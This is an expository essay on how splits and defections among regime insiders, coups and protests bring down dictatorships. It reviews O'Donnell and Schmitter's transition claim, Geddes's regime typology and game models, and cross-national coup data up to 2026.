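# Elite splits and defections as the trigger of authoritarian breakdown

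## What counts as a ruling elite, a split and the end of a regime

A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a government whose leaders do not owe their office to fair and reasonably competitive elections. Dictators depend on other people to command the troops, run the ministries and report what is happening in the provinces, and those people can stop doing this work or start doing it for a rival. Political scientists who study the end of dictatorships therefore spend much of their time on quarrels among these insiders. Insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds in the capital have, though the crowds get more news coverage.

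The most obvious service that insiders supply is coercion. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, points out that few rulers control enough force on their own to hold down a population, so they govern with allies such as party leaders and the generals in charge of repression. Insiders also help administer the state. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, borrow the political scientist Paul Lewis's argument that modern government is too complicated for one person, so the ruler has to delegate some authority, and the officials who receive it become an elite. Rulers depend on much the same people for information, including warnings about security threats. Frantz and Ezrow argue that a ruler who gains more control over the choice of advisers tends to get worse intelligence, because advisers who depend entirely on the ruler's favour keep bad news to themselves.

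The ruling elite, or insiders, are the people inside a regime whose cooperation the ruler needs to govern, such as senior officers, party leaders, security chiefs and top officials. The ruling coalition is the set of insiders whose joint support keeps the ruler in office. Toward the end of his life, the Syrian president Hafez al-Asad assembled a coalition for his son Bashar from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party. The two terms overlap heavily, but a central banker might be very hard to replace and still have no influence over whether the ruler stays. *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* (Kim and Sudduth, 2021) also distinguishes coalition members from people who hold posts in the government or security forces but have no access to the positions that carry real power, a distinction that matters for coups.

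### Splits, defections and coups

An elite split is a division among insiders, open or hidden, over who should rule or how. Walter Ulbricht, the communist leader of East Germany, tried to increase his power through purges and expulsions, but other members of his party opposed him and limited what he could do. This was a split, and it would have been one even if all his opponents had stayed in their posts and carried out his orders.

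Insiders defect when they withdraw their support, by leaving, joining opponents, plotting or refusing orders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force against the population. Ceaușescu was arrested within three days, and he was executed after a summary military trial. The army had defected, but Svolik treats the case as a popular uprising because the pressure came from protesters.

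A coup is narrower still, an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. This wording follows Powell and Thyne (2011). Their paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier datasets and found that they mixed coups with mutinies, riots and rumours. In Nigeria in 1975, for example, Yakubu Gowon's fellow officers overthrew him because they found him indecisive and because he no longer consulted the Supreme Military Council.

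Most of the words in that definition keep something out:

- When some Nepalese police revolted over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so it was a mutiny.
- A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, during mass protests, broke no law.
- Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in 2000, but nobody had made a visible move to take power (and governments have good reasons to invent plots).
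- Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, which makes his fall an invasion.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 staged a failed coup.

Other scholars define coups differently. Svolik counts any forced removal of a leader by regime insiders, which includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, limit the term to overthrows by members of the regime's own military. Powell and Thyne's definition falls between these two. It includes attempts by civilians, because a civilian often starts the attempt before knowing whether soldiers will follow. A definition limited to soldiers would leave out failures like that of Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt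 lacked military support. A figure for the share of dictators who fall to coups is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Coups also differ in how much they change. A reshuffling coup replaces the leader but leaves the same group in power, as when Argentine officers replaced the heads of their own junta in the early 1970s. A regime-change coup also replaces the group from which leaders come, as the officers who overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969 did. Kim and Sudduth argue that reshuffling coups typically come from members of the ruling coalition, who want a better leader without losing their own positions, while regime-change coups tend to come from people in the state apparatus whom the coalition has sidelined.

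### Three outcomes of a ruler's fall

Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly took over, and the regime continued with the same leadership group and basic rules. Mass protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, and Muslim clerics set up a radically different dictatorship. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after weeks of protest, and military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated to move the country toward democracy.

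Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, use these cases to distinguish three events that are easy to confuse. All three countries saw a leader exit. Only Iran and Tunisia saw regime breakdown, the end of the formal and informal rules that determine who can lead, whatever follows. Only Tunisia saw democratization, a breakdown followed by government chosen in competitive elections. Tunisia's democracy did not last, since President Kais Saied suspended the elected parliament in 2021, but the term applies however long the elected government survives. In the paper's data, about 45 percent of leadership changes in postwar autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

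Using one of these outcomes as a stand-in for another can produce a wrong answer. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, in a well-known book on democracy and development, concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But their data counted each unbroken stretch of authoritarian rule as one case, even if it contained several dictatorships, so the effect of a crisis that helped one dictatorship replace another would not have appeared in them. Geddes and colleagues reply that the book showed only that crises do not make democratization more likely.

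Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the set of basic rules, formal and informal, that identify the group leaders can come from and determine who influences the choice of leaders and policies. The definition includes informal rules because many dictatorships keep democratic-looking institutions for show. A requirement that the president come from a certain ethnic group, or from the highest-ranking officers, may determine who can rule even if it appears in no constitution. The leadership group is the small number of people who make the most important decisions and whose support the leader needs to survive. It corresponds closely to the ruling coalition.

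This body is much smaller than the "selectorate" of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which includes everyone with a formal say in selecting the leader. Susan Shirk and Philip Roeder had earlier used the same word for something close to the leadership group. Within the selectorate, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a "winning coalition", the part large enough to keep a leader in power, and they classify governments by the relative size of the two. Both are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy. Dominant-party rule combines a large selectorate with a small winning coalition.

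Geddes and colleagues agree that the ruler depends on a small group, but they classify regimes by whose interests that group represents and whether it can restrain the ruler. A junta and a military strongman might have the same ratio of coalition to selectorate, yet only the junta's members can check their leader. Frantz and Ezrow make the more practical objection that in most dictatorships nobody can tell who the selectorate is. For example, ordinary soldiers keep a military regime going, but they rarely if ever have a say in who leads it.

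The leadership group is also the basis for the usual classification of dictatorships:

- In a military regime, officers control policy and appointments, and the one at the top has to reckon with the others. The elite is the junta and often other senior commanders, as in Argentina between 1976 and 1983.
- In a dominant-party regime a ruling party has that control, usually through a politburo or central committee. China is the largest example.
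- In a personalist regime one person, unconstrained by party or army, controls policy and appointments and handpicks the coalition. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya was one, and a ruler in uniform belongs here too if the other officers cannot restrain him.
- In a monarchy a royal family holds control, as in Saudi Arabia.

Leader and regime tend to fall together in personalist regimes. The other types are better at replacing a ruler and carrying on.

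Geddes and colleagues date the end of a regime by one of three events. In the first, an opponent of the incumbents wins a competitive election and takes office. In the second, a coup, uprising, civil war or invasion ousts the government, and a government with different rules replaces it. In the third, the ruling group itself changes the rules so much that leaders, or the people who make major policies, now come from a different group. Applying these criteria to every country with more than a million people, they count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010.

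Iran is a current case to which these definitions can be applied. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that US and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and that his son Mojtaba was appointed a week later. By July a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions, and *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) said it was unclear what power Mojtaba held. In December *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) described him as consolidating power. On these accounts, Iran has had a leader exit but, so far, no regime breakdown. That judgement would change if, for instance, military commanders began choosing supreme leaders from their own ranks and the clergy lost its say.

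### Where the definitions strain

Coups by one set of officers against another are the hardest events to classify. If a general from the military command council replaces the ruling general, Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader. If the new officers draw their support from different ethnic groups, regions or religions, they record a new regime, even though soldiers ruled before and soldiers rule after. Their example is Burkina Faso, where they treat the replacement of Colonel Saye Zerbo's government by Captain Thomas Sankara's as a regime change because Sankara's faction had its roots in different ethnic groups. (They shorten the story. A group of junior and non-commissioned officers under Jean-Baptiste Ouedraogo, an army surgeon, ousted Zerbo in November 1982, and Sankara ousted Ouedraogo the following August, as the Center for Systemic Peace sets out in its chronology.)

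There is a decent argument for the rule. A military council from one ethnic group represents different interests than a council from another, and ethnic exclusion has often motivated people to overthrow governments. But researchers have to judge whether ethnicity mattered in each country. Geddes and colleagues apply the rule only where case studies describe ethnicity as central to political conflict, which reduces the risk of error but does not remove it.

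By the same reasoning, they date a new regime in Cameroon from 1983. Paul Biya succeeded Ahmadou Ahidjo peacefully, then concentrated power in his own southern ethnic group at the expense of the multiethnic coalition he had inherited. The old regime ended because the ruler discarded his coalition, whereas most people picture a regime breaking down when its ruler is overthrown.

Zerbo's fall also shows why "elite" is hard to define. Sergeants belong to the state apparatus, so their overthrow of Zerbo in 1982 was a coup, but it's hard to say that a ruler needs the cooperation of any particular sergeant. If everyone in uniform counts as elite, every military coup is an elite split by definition, and no military coup could disprove the claim that splits must come first. If only the top ranks count, Zerbo's fall might be a counterexample, unless the senior officers had already divided among themselves.

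Scholars who agree on what a regime is can still disagree about when one ended. For Geddes and colleagues, Iran had a single regime from 1925 to 1979, the monarchy of Reza Shah Pahlavi and then of his son. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use almost the same definition but count three. The first ends with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941, and the second with the CIA-backed coup that removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, in 1953. They argue that an elected prime minister had real power before the coup and that the Shah ruled personally after it, so the rules had changed even though the monarchy remained. They also count the confused weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic in April as a separate regime.

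Powell and Thyne class the 1953 events in Iran as a coup because Iranians carried them out and foreigners only assisted. Whether the coup ended a regime depends on the dataset. Djuve and colleagues seem right that who governed Iran changed, while Geddes and colleagues are right that the same family kept the throne. The two datasets also differ beyond Iran. Over the country-years that both cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. Counting nearly twice as many regimes leaves far more breakdowns to explain, and the share that began with a split at the top could easily differ too.

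These definitions leave open how the events are connected. According to the University of Oslo's *Project Overview* for ELITE, a research project on authoritarian governments, it remains unclear which divisions among insiders matter and whether the change they bring is democratic. An older and stronger claim is that a regime cannot break down without an elite split, and the first question is whether that is true. All of these definitions also assume that people do the ruler's work and can refuse to do it, which raises a second question. If a ruler handed the work of officials, informants and soldiers to AI, would splits and defections stop mattering, or would the power to remove the ruler pass to whoever, or whatever, did the work instead?

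## The claim that no transition begins without a split among insiders

The best-known version of this claim is narrower than the one people usually repeat. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) wrote in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* that "there is no transition whose beginning is not the consequence ...". They saw the main division as between hardliners, who want to keep authoritarian rule as it is, and softliners, who come to favour some opening.

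They define a transition as the interval between one regime and the next, which can end in democracy, another dictatorship or confusion. It begins when the rulers announce that they will extend people's rights and people believe them. So the claim concerns how an opening starts. It does not cover every regime breakdown, though readers often assume it does, and it leaves open whether democracy follows. The claim is also partly true by definition, because if a transition starts with an act of the rulers, somebody inside the regime always has to start it.

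The book came out of a project that the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington sponsored between 1979 and 1981, when generals still governed much of South America. Guillermo O'Donnell had directed a research centre in Buenos Aires under threats from both the army and left-wing guerrillas, as Biekart (2015) recounts in *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change*. Adam Przeworski, who also took part, recalls in *Democratization Revisited* that the group cared above all about stopping the killing. That probably explains why its members paid so much attention to rulers who might negotiate.

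Brazil and Spain fitted the claim directly. In both, senior regime figures decided to liberalize (ease repression without giving up power) while the opposition was weak and disorganized. In Portugal, the officers who opened the regime in 1974 came from the middle ranks, and crowds soon pushed them from liberalizing to democratizing. The claim relies more on the word "indirect" in Greece, Peru and Argentina around 1970, where strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to open. Even there, O'Donnell and Schmitter point out, it took several putsches and purges before the softliners controlled enough of the government and the army to act on the decision.

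### How a small opening grows

The argument starts from a weakness of dictatorships after 1945. Unlike fascist regimes between the wars, most could not present themselves as a permanent alternative to parliaments, so they promised democracy at some later date and justified their rule in the meantime by economic growth or public order.

Hardliners and softliners disagree about what to do with that promise. Some hardliners only want to keep their jobs, and a government could buy them out. The core of the group detests democracy and believes the regime can do without it or hide behind a facade. Softliners may have been just as willing to repress people in the early years, but they come to believe that the regime will eventually need some kind of election to justify itself, and that waiting too long will make a controlled opening harder.

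The best time for softliners to open the political system is when the economy is booming and the regime is popular, but few insiders then see any reason to take the risk. Many regimes therefore open late, when they are already in trouble.

When softliners get their way, they open the regime only a little. They might restore some individual rights or hold tightly controlled consultations. But once people find that they can speak and meet at less risk, protest becomes easier, and unions, parties and associations revive faster than the softliners planned.

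The softliners then play what O'Donnell and Schmitter call coup poker. They tell the opposition to accept the limits or the old order will return. The threat works for a while. But a coup to stop the opening would have to overthrow the softliners too, and as everyone comes to see this, the softliners realize that they share the opposition's interest in preventing one. Each new strike also increases the force hardliners would need to close the regime again, and an army with respected softliners among its officers may split while using it.

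O'Donnell and Schmitter conclude that when a coup seems near, opponents should usually spread their activity more widely instead of going quiet. But if opponents threaten the army's chain of command, the country's borders or private property, even softliners will prefer repression. Still, among the transitions in the project, successful coups interrupted only Bolivia's and, as a rather special case, Turkey's.

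### Why a reformer might never open

Przeworski pointed out that the opposition divides as well. *Democracy and the Market* (1991) describes four players, with hardliners and reformers inside the regime and moderates and radicals outside it. Reformers are softliners who will negotiate a change of regime. Moderates, unlike radicals, will accept guarantees for the old elite. A negotiated exit needs a deal between reformers and moderates, but the reformers also have to win over or neutralize the hardliners, who often command the troops. The moderates have little to offer in such a deal unless they can restrain the radicals, who can often organize mass protests.

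His earlier working paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, argues that a regime begins to crack when some insiders look for support outside the ruling bloc. An insider who moves before enough others do can expect punishment, but one who waits too long ends up on the losing side. (Formal models of loyalty develop this idea further.) Insiders therefore watch for signs that their colleagues are about to move, such as a dying leader, an economic crisis or mass unrest. This makes the claim that "the split came first" ambiguous, because a crisis matters partly because it leads insiders to expect a split.

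A softliner who thinks ahead may decide not to open the regime at all. Hermansson's *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (1992) reconstructs Przeworski's reasoning as a game between a regime that wants a limited opening and an opposition that wants to bring the regime down but fears an open fight. The table lists the four possible outcomes and how each side ranks them.

| | Opposition accepts the limits | Opposition pushes further |
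|---|---|---|
| **Regime opens** | Limited opening (regime's 1st choice, opposition's 2nd) | Regime collapses (regime's 4th choice, opposition's 1st) |
| **Regime stays closed or cracks down** | Dictatorship as before (regime's 2nd choice, opposition's 3rd) | Open conflict and harsher repression (regime's 3rd choice, opposition's 4th) |

None of these outcomes is stable. After a limited opening, the opposition does better by pushing further. The regime then prefers to crack down, and in response the opposition prefers to back off. Once it has, the regime again prefers to open.

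If the regime moves first and can foresee the opposition's reply, it will stay closed. The opposition will then keep quiet and the regime will get its second-best outcome, whereas opening would lead the opposition to push further and leave the regime with its worst. Both sides would prefer a limited opening, but the opposition would have to commit to restraint beforehand, and Hermansson does not think such an agreement very realistic.

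This would explain why, as Hermansson notes, attempts at liberalization in communist countries before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms eventually ended in repression. But some regimes do open and fall, so at least one assumption must fail in those cases. Hermansson suggests that the Helsinki accords of 1975 made repression more damaging to regimes by encouraging more media coverage of dissidents. If open conflict becomes the regime's worst outcome, opening is its better choice whatever the opposition does, and the regime collapses. In Przeworski's book, regimes may also open because softliners misjudge how opponents will behave or how well repression would work, or because some softliners wanted democracy all along and hid it from their colleagues.

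### Necessary, sufficient or the trigger

People who cite the 1986 claim may mean that a split is necessary for a transition, that it is sufficient for one, or that it is the trigger, the event that comes first and sets off the rest.

A split is clearly not sufficient for a transition, and O'Donnell and Schmitter never argued that it was. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the Soviet regime carried on for decades. Even when a split leads to liberalization, the liberalization sometimes ends in renewed repression, as Mainwaring (1989) points out in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*.

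Whether a split is necessary depends on the outcome in question. It isn't necessary for regime breakdown, because a united regime can lose a war. Brooker lists foreign conquest among the endings in *Democratisation*, along with revolution and the death of a personal dictator. Przeworski's working paper suggests that most dictatorships fell in foreign or civil wars, because cohesive regimes cannot compromise. O'Donnell and Schmitter themselves treat Italy, where the Allies invaded, as an exception to their emphasis on domestic causes.

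A split among insiders is more plausibly necessary when the rulers themselves begin the opening. Mainwaring accepts that it is necessary, arguing that it is hard to imagine a regime changing while its whole coalition is determined to stay in power, but this is close to true by definition. O'Donnell and Schmitter argue more usefully that opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that keeps its cohesion, its capacity to repress and its will to do so. A regime that opened while its insiders were still united would count against their argument, as would a leadership that agreed collectively that it was time to open.

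O'Donnell and Schmitter give Brazil and Spain as examples of a split directly causing a transition. Yet they also write that the more successful regimes, including these two, chose to open without much prior internal disintegration. They add that such decisions usually hide rising tensions, and in Brazil they can point to real factions in the army. Even so, a reader might ask how deep a disagreement has to be to count as an important division.

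Mainwaring describes a sequence that Argentina seems to have followed between 1969 and 1973. Insiders quarrel over something unrelated to democracy, such as how far to open the economy to foreign markets. Nobody in the regime wants to liberalize politically, but opponents use the quarrel to mobilize, and softliners appear only once the regime is losing control. The sequence does include an early split among insiders, but the split between hardliners and softliners comes later, in response to pressure from outside the regime.

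In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, written after the Arab uprisings of 2011, Schmitter still held that mass mobilization tended to follow the start of a transition. He allowed for "a few exceptions" but listed nine: Peru, South Korea, the Philippines, Czechoslovakia, South Africa, Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria. He also conceded that elites often acted out of fear of larger protests later. If insiders split because they expect mass protest, the split comes first, but the expected protest is a large part of its cause.

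### Splits found after the fact

Schmitter argues that dictators have become better at crushing revolutionaries and diverting reformers, but cannot prevent factions in their own ranks. A critic could reply that if no ruler can prevent factions, the regimes that survived had them too, so their presence does not explain why other regimes fell. Geddes (2004) notes in *Authoritarian Breakdown* that factions occur in all kinds of government. She accepts that case studies found factions in the Spanish and Portuguese regimes, but is less convinced that these factions caused the change.

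So a split might be necessary for a transition in the way that oxygen is necessary for a house fire, which is true but does little to explain why a particular house burned. The words "important" and "indirect" make the problem worse, because a historian who knows that a regime fell can look back, find a quarrel, call it important and link it to the fall through any number of steps. The evidence is also lopsided. When a regime falls, archives open and former ministers write memoirs about their rivals, while the quarrels inside surviving regimes stay mostly secret. The Wilson Center project included few stable dictatorships for comparison, since it chose countries because they had made a transition or might soon make one.

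To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as an important split. They could record purges of senior figures, resignations from a ruling council, failed coups and public dissent by top officials for every regime in every year, including the regimes that lasted, and record protests in the same way. The claim would gain support if these signs of a split were clearly more common just before openings than in other years, and if they usually appeared before protests grew. It would lose support if the signs were no more common before openings, or if regimes often opened without them. Defenders would also have to stop arguing that a regime with no visible split must have had a hidden one.

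### Officers, party officials and a ruler's circle

In the most influential amendment to the claim, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) argued that it holds for military regimes but mostly fails elsewhere. Military regimes were common among the Latin American cases behind the early research. Splits happen in every kind of regime, but insiders' reasons to stay together differ from one kind to another.

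According to Geddes, most professional officers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the armed forces than about who governs. The worst outcome for them is a civil war within the army. She compares their position to Battle of the Sexes, a standard game in game theory. One member of a couple prefers a film and the other the opera, but each would rather attend the other's choice together than go out alone.

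In her example, most officers prefer to stay in the barracks and a minority wants to take power. If everyone stays in the barracks, the majority gets a payoff of 5 and the minority 4. If everyone intervenes, the majority gets 4 and the minority 5. If the minority tries alone and fails, the majority gets 3 and the minority −20, because its members face demotion, court martial or execution. If the majority seizes power while the minority opposes it, the majority gets 0 and the minority −10. Neither faction therefore wants to move without the other. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

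Spain's failed coup of 1981 illustrates how much officers want to end up on the same side. Many sympathized with the plotters, and Geddes thinks most would have gone along if King Juan Carlos had not immediately phoned senior commanders to say he would resist. One conspirator later said that next time they should cut the king's phone line.

The same preferences lead a divided junta to give up office. When quarrels over policy or leadership threaten to break up the army, most officers would rather return to the barracks together than stay in government and risk a fight. They lose little by leaving, since all but the most senior can usually resume their careers, and nervous civilian governments often raise their pay and budgets. Linz and Stepan, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, likewise observe that officers see themselves as a permanent part of the state, with interests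 that outlast any one government.

Unlike military officers, party officials cannot return to the barracks if they leave government. They want office, whether for policy, influence or money, and the safest way to keep it is to stay united. Geddes models this as a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the animal only if nobody leaves the circle. When both factions are in office, the leader's faction gets 10 and its rivals get 8. If the leader's faction drives the rivals out but the party keeps power, the payoffs are 9 and 3. If the party loses power and only the rivals find places in opposition, the leader's faction gets 1 and the rivals get 5. If everyone is out, both get nothing. Each faction does best when both stay in office, so leaders tend to co-opt rivals, and ordinary officials avoid taking sides in a leadership struggle until they see who wins.

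A personal ruler's circle has even stronger reasons to stay with the regime. Members who fall from favour may face poverty, exile, prison or assassination, and those who remain may gain when others are excluded, because fewer people share the spoils. They usually have no political base of their own, and the regime's corruption has compromised them. Geddes expects them to stay until the ruler dies or the money runs out. An economic collapse so deep that the ruler can't pay soldiers and officials might make them defect, but an ordinary recession won't.

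She compared these predictions with data on 163 regimes in 94 countries, leaving out monarchies and regimes that had lasted less than three years. The table gives her results for the three pure types, excluding regimes that a foreign power kept in place. Single-party regimes are roughly what her later work calls dominant-party regimes.

| Regime type | Average length of regimes that had ended | Share surviving in 1998 | Average share ending in each five-year period | Change in income per head in the year before the fall |
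|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years (31 regimes) | 11% | 35% | +0.4% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years (43 regimes) | 16% | 20% | −0.5% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years (17 regimes) | 50% | 8% | about −4% |

Military regimes were the shortest-lived. On average they fell without an economic crisis, whereas single-party regimes that fell had usually been through a severe one. Military rulers most often negotiated their exit from power, and 31 percent of transitions from military rule led to stable democracies. Only 16 percent of personalist breakdowns led to stable democracies, and 49 percent led to another dictatorship.

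This evidence fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the figures measure how long regimes lasted, not whether a split came before the end. The classification may also exaggerate the gap. Geddes generally classified regimes that changed character by their later period, so a junta whose leader made himself sole ruler could count as personalist. This removes some of the more durable cases from the military group, regardless of what officers want. Her three-year minimum has the opposite effect, because most of the short episodes it leaves out were military. Eric Nordlinger, who included them, found that military regimes lasted only five years on average.

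### Pressure from below and rulers' mistakes

If Geddes is right, the claim never fit most of Africa or Eastern Europe well. She quotes the conclusion of *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997), Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle's study of 42 African countries, that transitions there came more commonly from below, with rulers resisting for as long as they could. She adds that popular protest was the main reason elites began to negotiate in a number of African and East European countries, while in most of Latin America protest grew only after the opening had begun.

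Defenders can reply that the African splits were indirect. Personal rulers had held their coalitions together with jobs and money. By the early 1990s, economic crisis and the reforms that foreign lenders demanded had left them with too little to hand out, and Geddes herself writes that allies and supporters then deserted. Insiders did defect, but they left because the rewards had dried up, not because softliners had persuaded their colleagues to liberalize. Defenders who make this reply keep the split as one step in the process but give up the claim that it started the transition.

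The claim holds up better in parts of Eastern Europe. Hermansson cites the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who saw an enlightened minority in the ruling parties of Poland and Hungary leading change from above, under popular pressure that was stronger in Poland. Events abroad set off the changes in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which looked more like revolutions. Much depended there on whether the security forces would act against the crowds.

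*Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) calls for more attention to civil society and to people's capacity to act together. Haggard and Kaufman's earlier article, *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found distributive conflict, a struggle between elites and masses over who gets what, in just over half of them. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that elites might have driven the rest, and that where there was distributive conflict, protest may have succeeded by dividing rulers over whether to repress or concede. But if protest divides the rulers, then protest is the trigger, and the defender can still say that a split is necessary but not that it comes first.

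Daniel Treisman objects that theories of this kind credit rulers with too much foresight. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), he reviewed the history of democratizations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by incumbents might explain up to a third of them. In about two thirds, rulers trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened their hold on it. They called elections or started wars that they lost, ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began limited reforms and lost control of them, or chose a leader who turned out to be a covert democrat.

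Much of this is compatible with the 1986 argument, in which softliners regularly overestimate their control. Mainwaring gives the example of Alejandro Lanusse, the Argentine general who conceded almost everything he had hoped to block in the transition of the early 1970s. Misjudgement is also one of the main ways an opening can happen in Przeworski's game. A covert democrat at the top fits the argument too, as a softliner whom the hardliners failed to spot.

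Lost wars are harder for defenders of the claim to explain, because a united leadership can blunder into one. O'Donnell and Schmitter argued in 1986 that the Greek and Argentine regimes got into disasters in Cyprus and the Falklands because they were already tottering. In a note to his later retrospective, Schmitter instead writes that military miscalculations triggered the transitions in Portugal, Greece and Argentina, and that factionalism inside the regimes then increased dramatically. On that account, the splits helped bring these regimes down, but they grew out of military failure.

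## How often dictators lose power to coups, and what follows

Many splits stay hidden, so researchers have mostly counted coups and rulers' departures instead. The share of departures that insiders account for depends mostly on which departures researchers count.

### Counting the exits

The most quoted figure, from Svolik's data on dictators between 1946 and 2008, is that insiders removed more than two thirds of those who lost office by non-constitutional means, such as coups, uprisings and foreign invasions. That figure excludes rulers who died naturally, reached a term limit or handed over power under the regime's own rules. McGovern notes in *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016) that only about two thirds of all the dictators in the same data left by non-constitutional means. Insiders therefore removed about 45 of every 100 dictators who left office.

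Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) report in *Mass Protests and the Military* that coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protest removed 7 percent. Both studies calculate their figures as shares of all exits, so the difference from the other study's 45 percent must come from which cases they cover or how coders classified them.

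Much of the difference between coup counts could come from how coders classify a leader's exit. Erich Honecker resigned as leader of East Germany's communist party in October 1989, citing poor health. In fact, his colleagues had pressed him to quit because they feared that his hard line on the growing protests would bring them all down. Svolik's broad definition of a coup could include this case, but a coder who relied on the official announcement would record an ordinary resignation.

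Hosni Mubarak's fall in Egypt in 2011 is harder still to classify. Croissant and colleagues call it a bloodless military coup, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, list it among the ousters caused by protest. Both descriptions are fair, since the generals removed him after crowds filled the streets. But recording only one cause for each exit leaves out the role of either the crowds or the generals. Djuve and colleagues deal with this by coding each regime's end twice, once with the process they judge most important and once with every process that contributed.

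Counts of fallen dictators also give extra weight to unstable countries. McGovern reports that the median dictator in Svolik's data lasted three and a half years and that only about one in ten lasted twenty. Fidel Castro counts once for about fifty years in power, while a country with a coup every two years adds a fallen dictator each time. The share of exits that were coups is therefore a poor guide to a particular ruler's risk of a coup in a given year.

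### Fewer coups, then more

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than a tenth in the last decade they studied. Over roughly the same time, the share who fell to revolts (protests, uprisings, strikes and riots) rose from 4 percent during the Cold War to 12 percent after it. Revolts accounted for one ouster in four between 2010 and 2012, but that short period includes the Arab uprisings.

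The share of exits through coups fell by some forty percentage points and the share through revolts rose by only eight, so most of the difference must have gone to other exits, such as elections, term limits, resignations and natural deaths. Some of these leave insiders with plenty of influence. For example, senior members of a party whose leaders retire on schedule have less need of a coup, but they may still choose who rules.

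Kendall-Taylor and Frantz thought revolts might become even more common because social media made protest easier to organize. They did not predict the rise in coups in 2021, when five succeeded, four in Africa and one in Myanmar. The world had averaged about one successful coup a year over the previous decade, according to the news site Noon Post, which draws on Powell and Thyne's data.

Using the same data, Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Mali had one in 2020. Index on Censorship lists eight more successful coups from 2021 to 2023, two in Burkina Faso and one each in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau followed in 2025. Since 1950 Africa has had 111 successful coups and, on the most likely reading of Yekple and Mitkov's figures, 112 failed ones. Powell and Thyne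 have since added a failed attempt in Niger in August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions to their data are coming.

Other totals differ slightly. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) counted ten successful coups in five years, as of the day a coup attempt failed in Benin. Cases like Chad could account for such differences. A military council took power there in 2021 after President Idriss Déby died of battlefield wounds, so the soldiers pushed aside the constitutional successor without unseating a sitting president.

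Africa's eleven coups and Myanmar's one between 2020 and 2025 come to two a year. That is double the rate of the decade before, but well below the 1950 to 2017 average of about three and a half successful coups a year. The average is based on Powell and Thyne's total of 235, as reported in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021).

The recent coups also can't be compared directly with the shares that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report, because those shares cover only autocrats. The presidents whom soldiers overthrew in Mali in 2020 and Niger in 2023 had won elections. Ali Bongo of Gabon, whose family had ruled for 56 years, does belong in a count of fallen dictators, as does the officer who lost power in Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022, eight months after leading the first. A fair update of the 2014 figures would need a full list of the autocrats who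 have left office since 2012, whether or not a coup removed them.

The decline in coups looks less permanent over a longer period. Djuve and colleagues cover more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016, including democracies, and sort their endings into fourteen categories. Coups by the military and by others, such as princes or party members, are together the most common way for a regime to end. Coups that ended regimes were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, but rarer around 1800 and 1900. Uprisings also peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, so the recent rise in revolts has precedents too.

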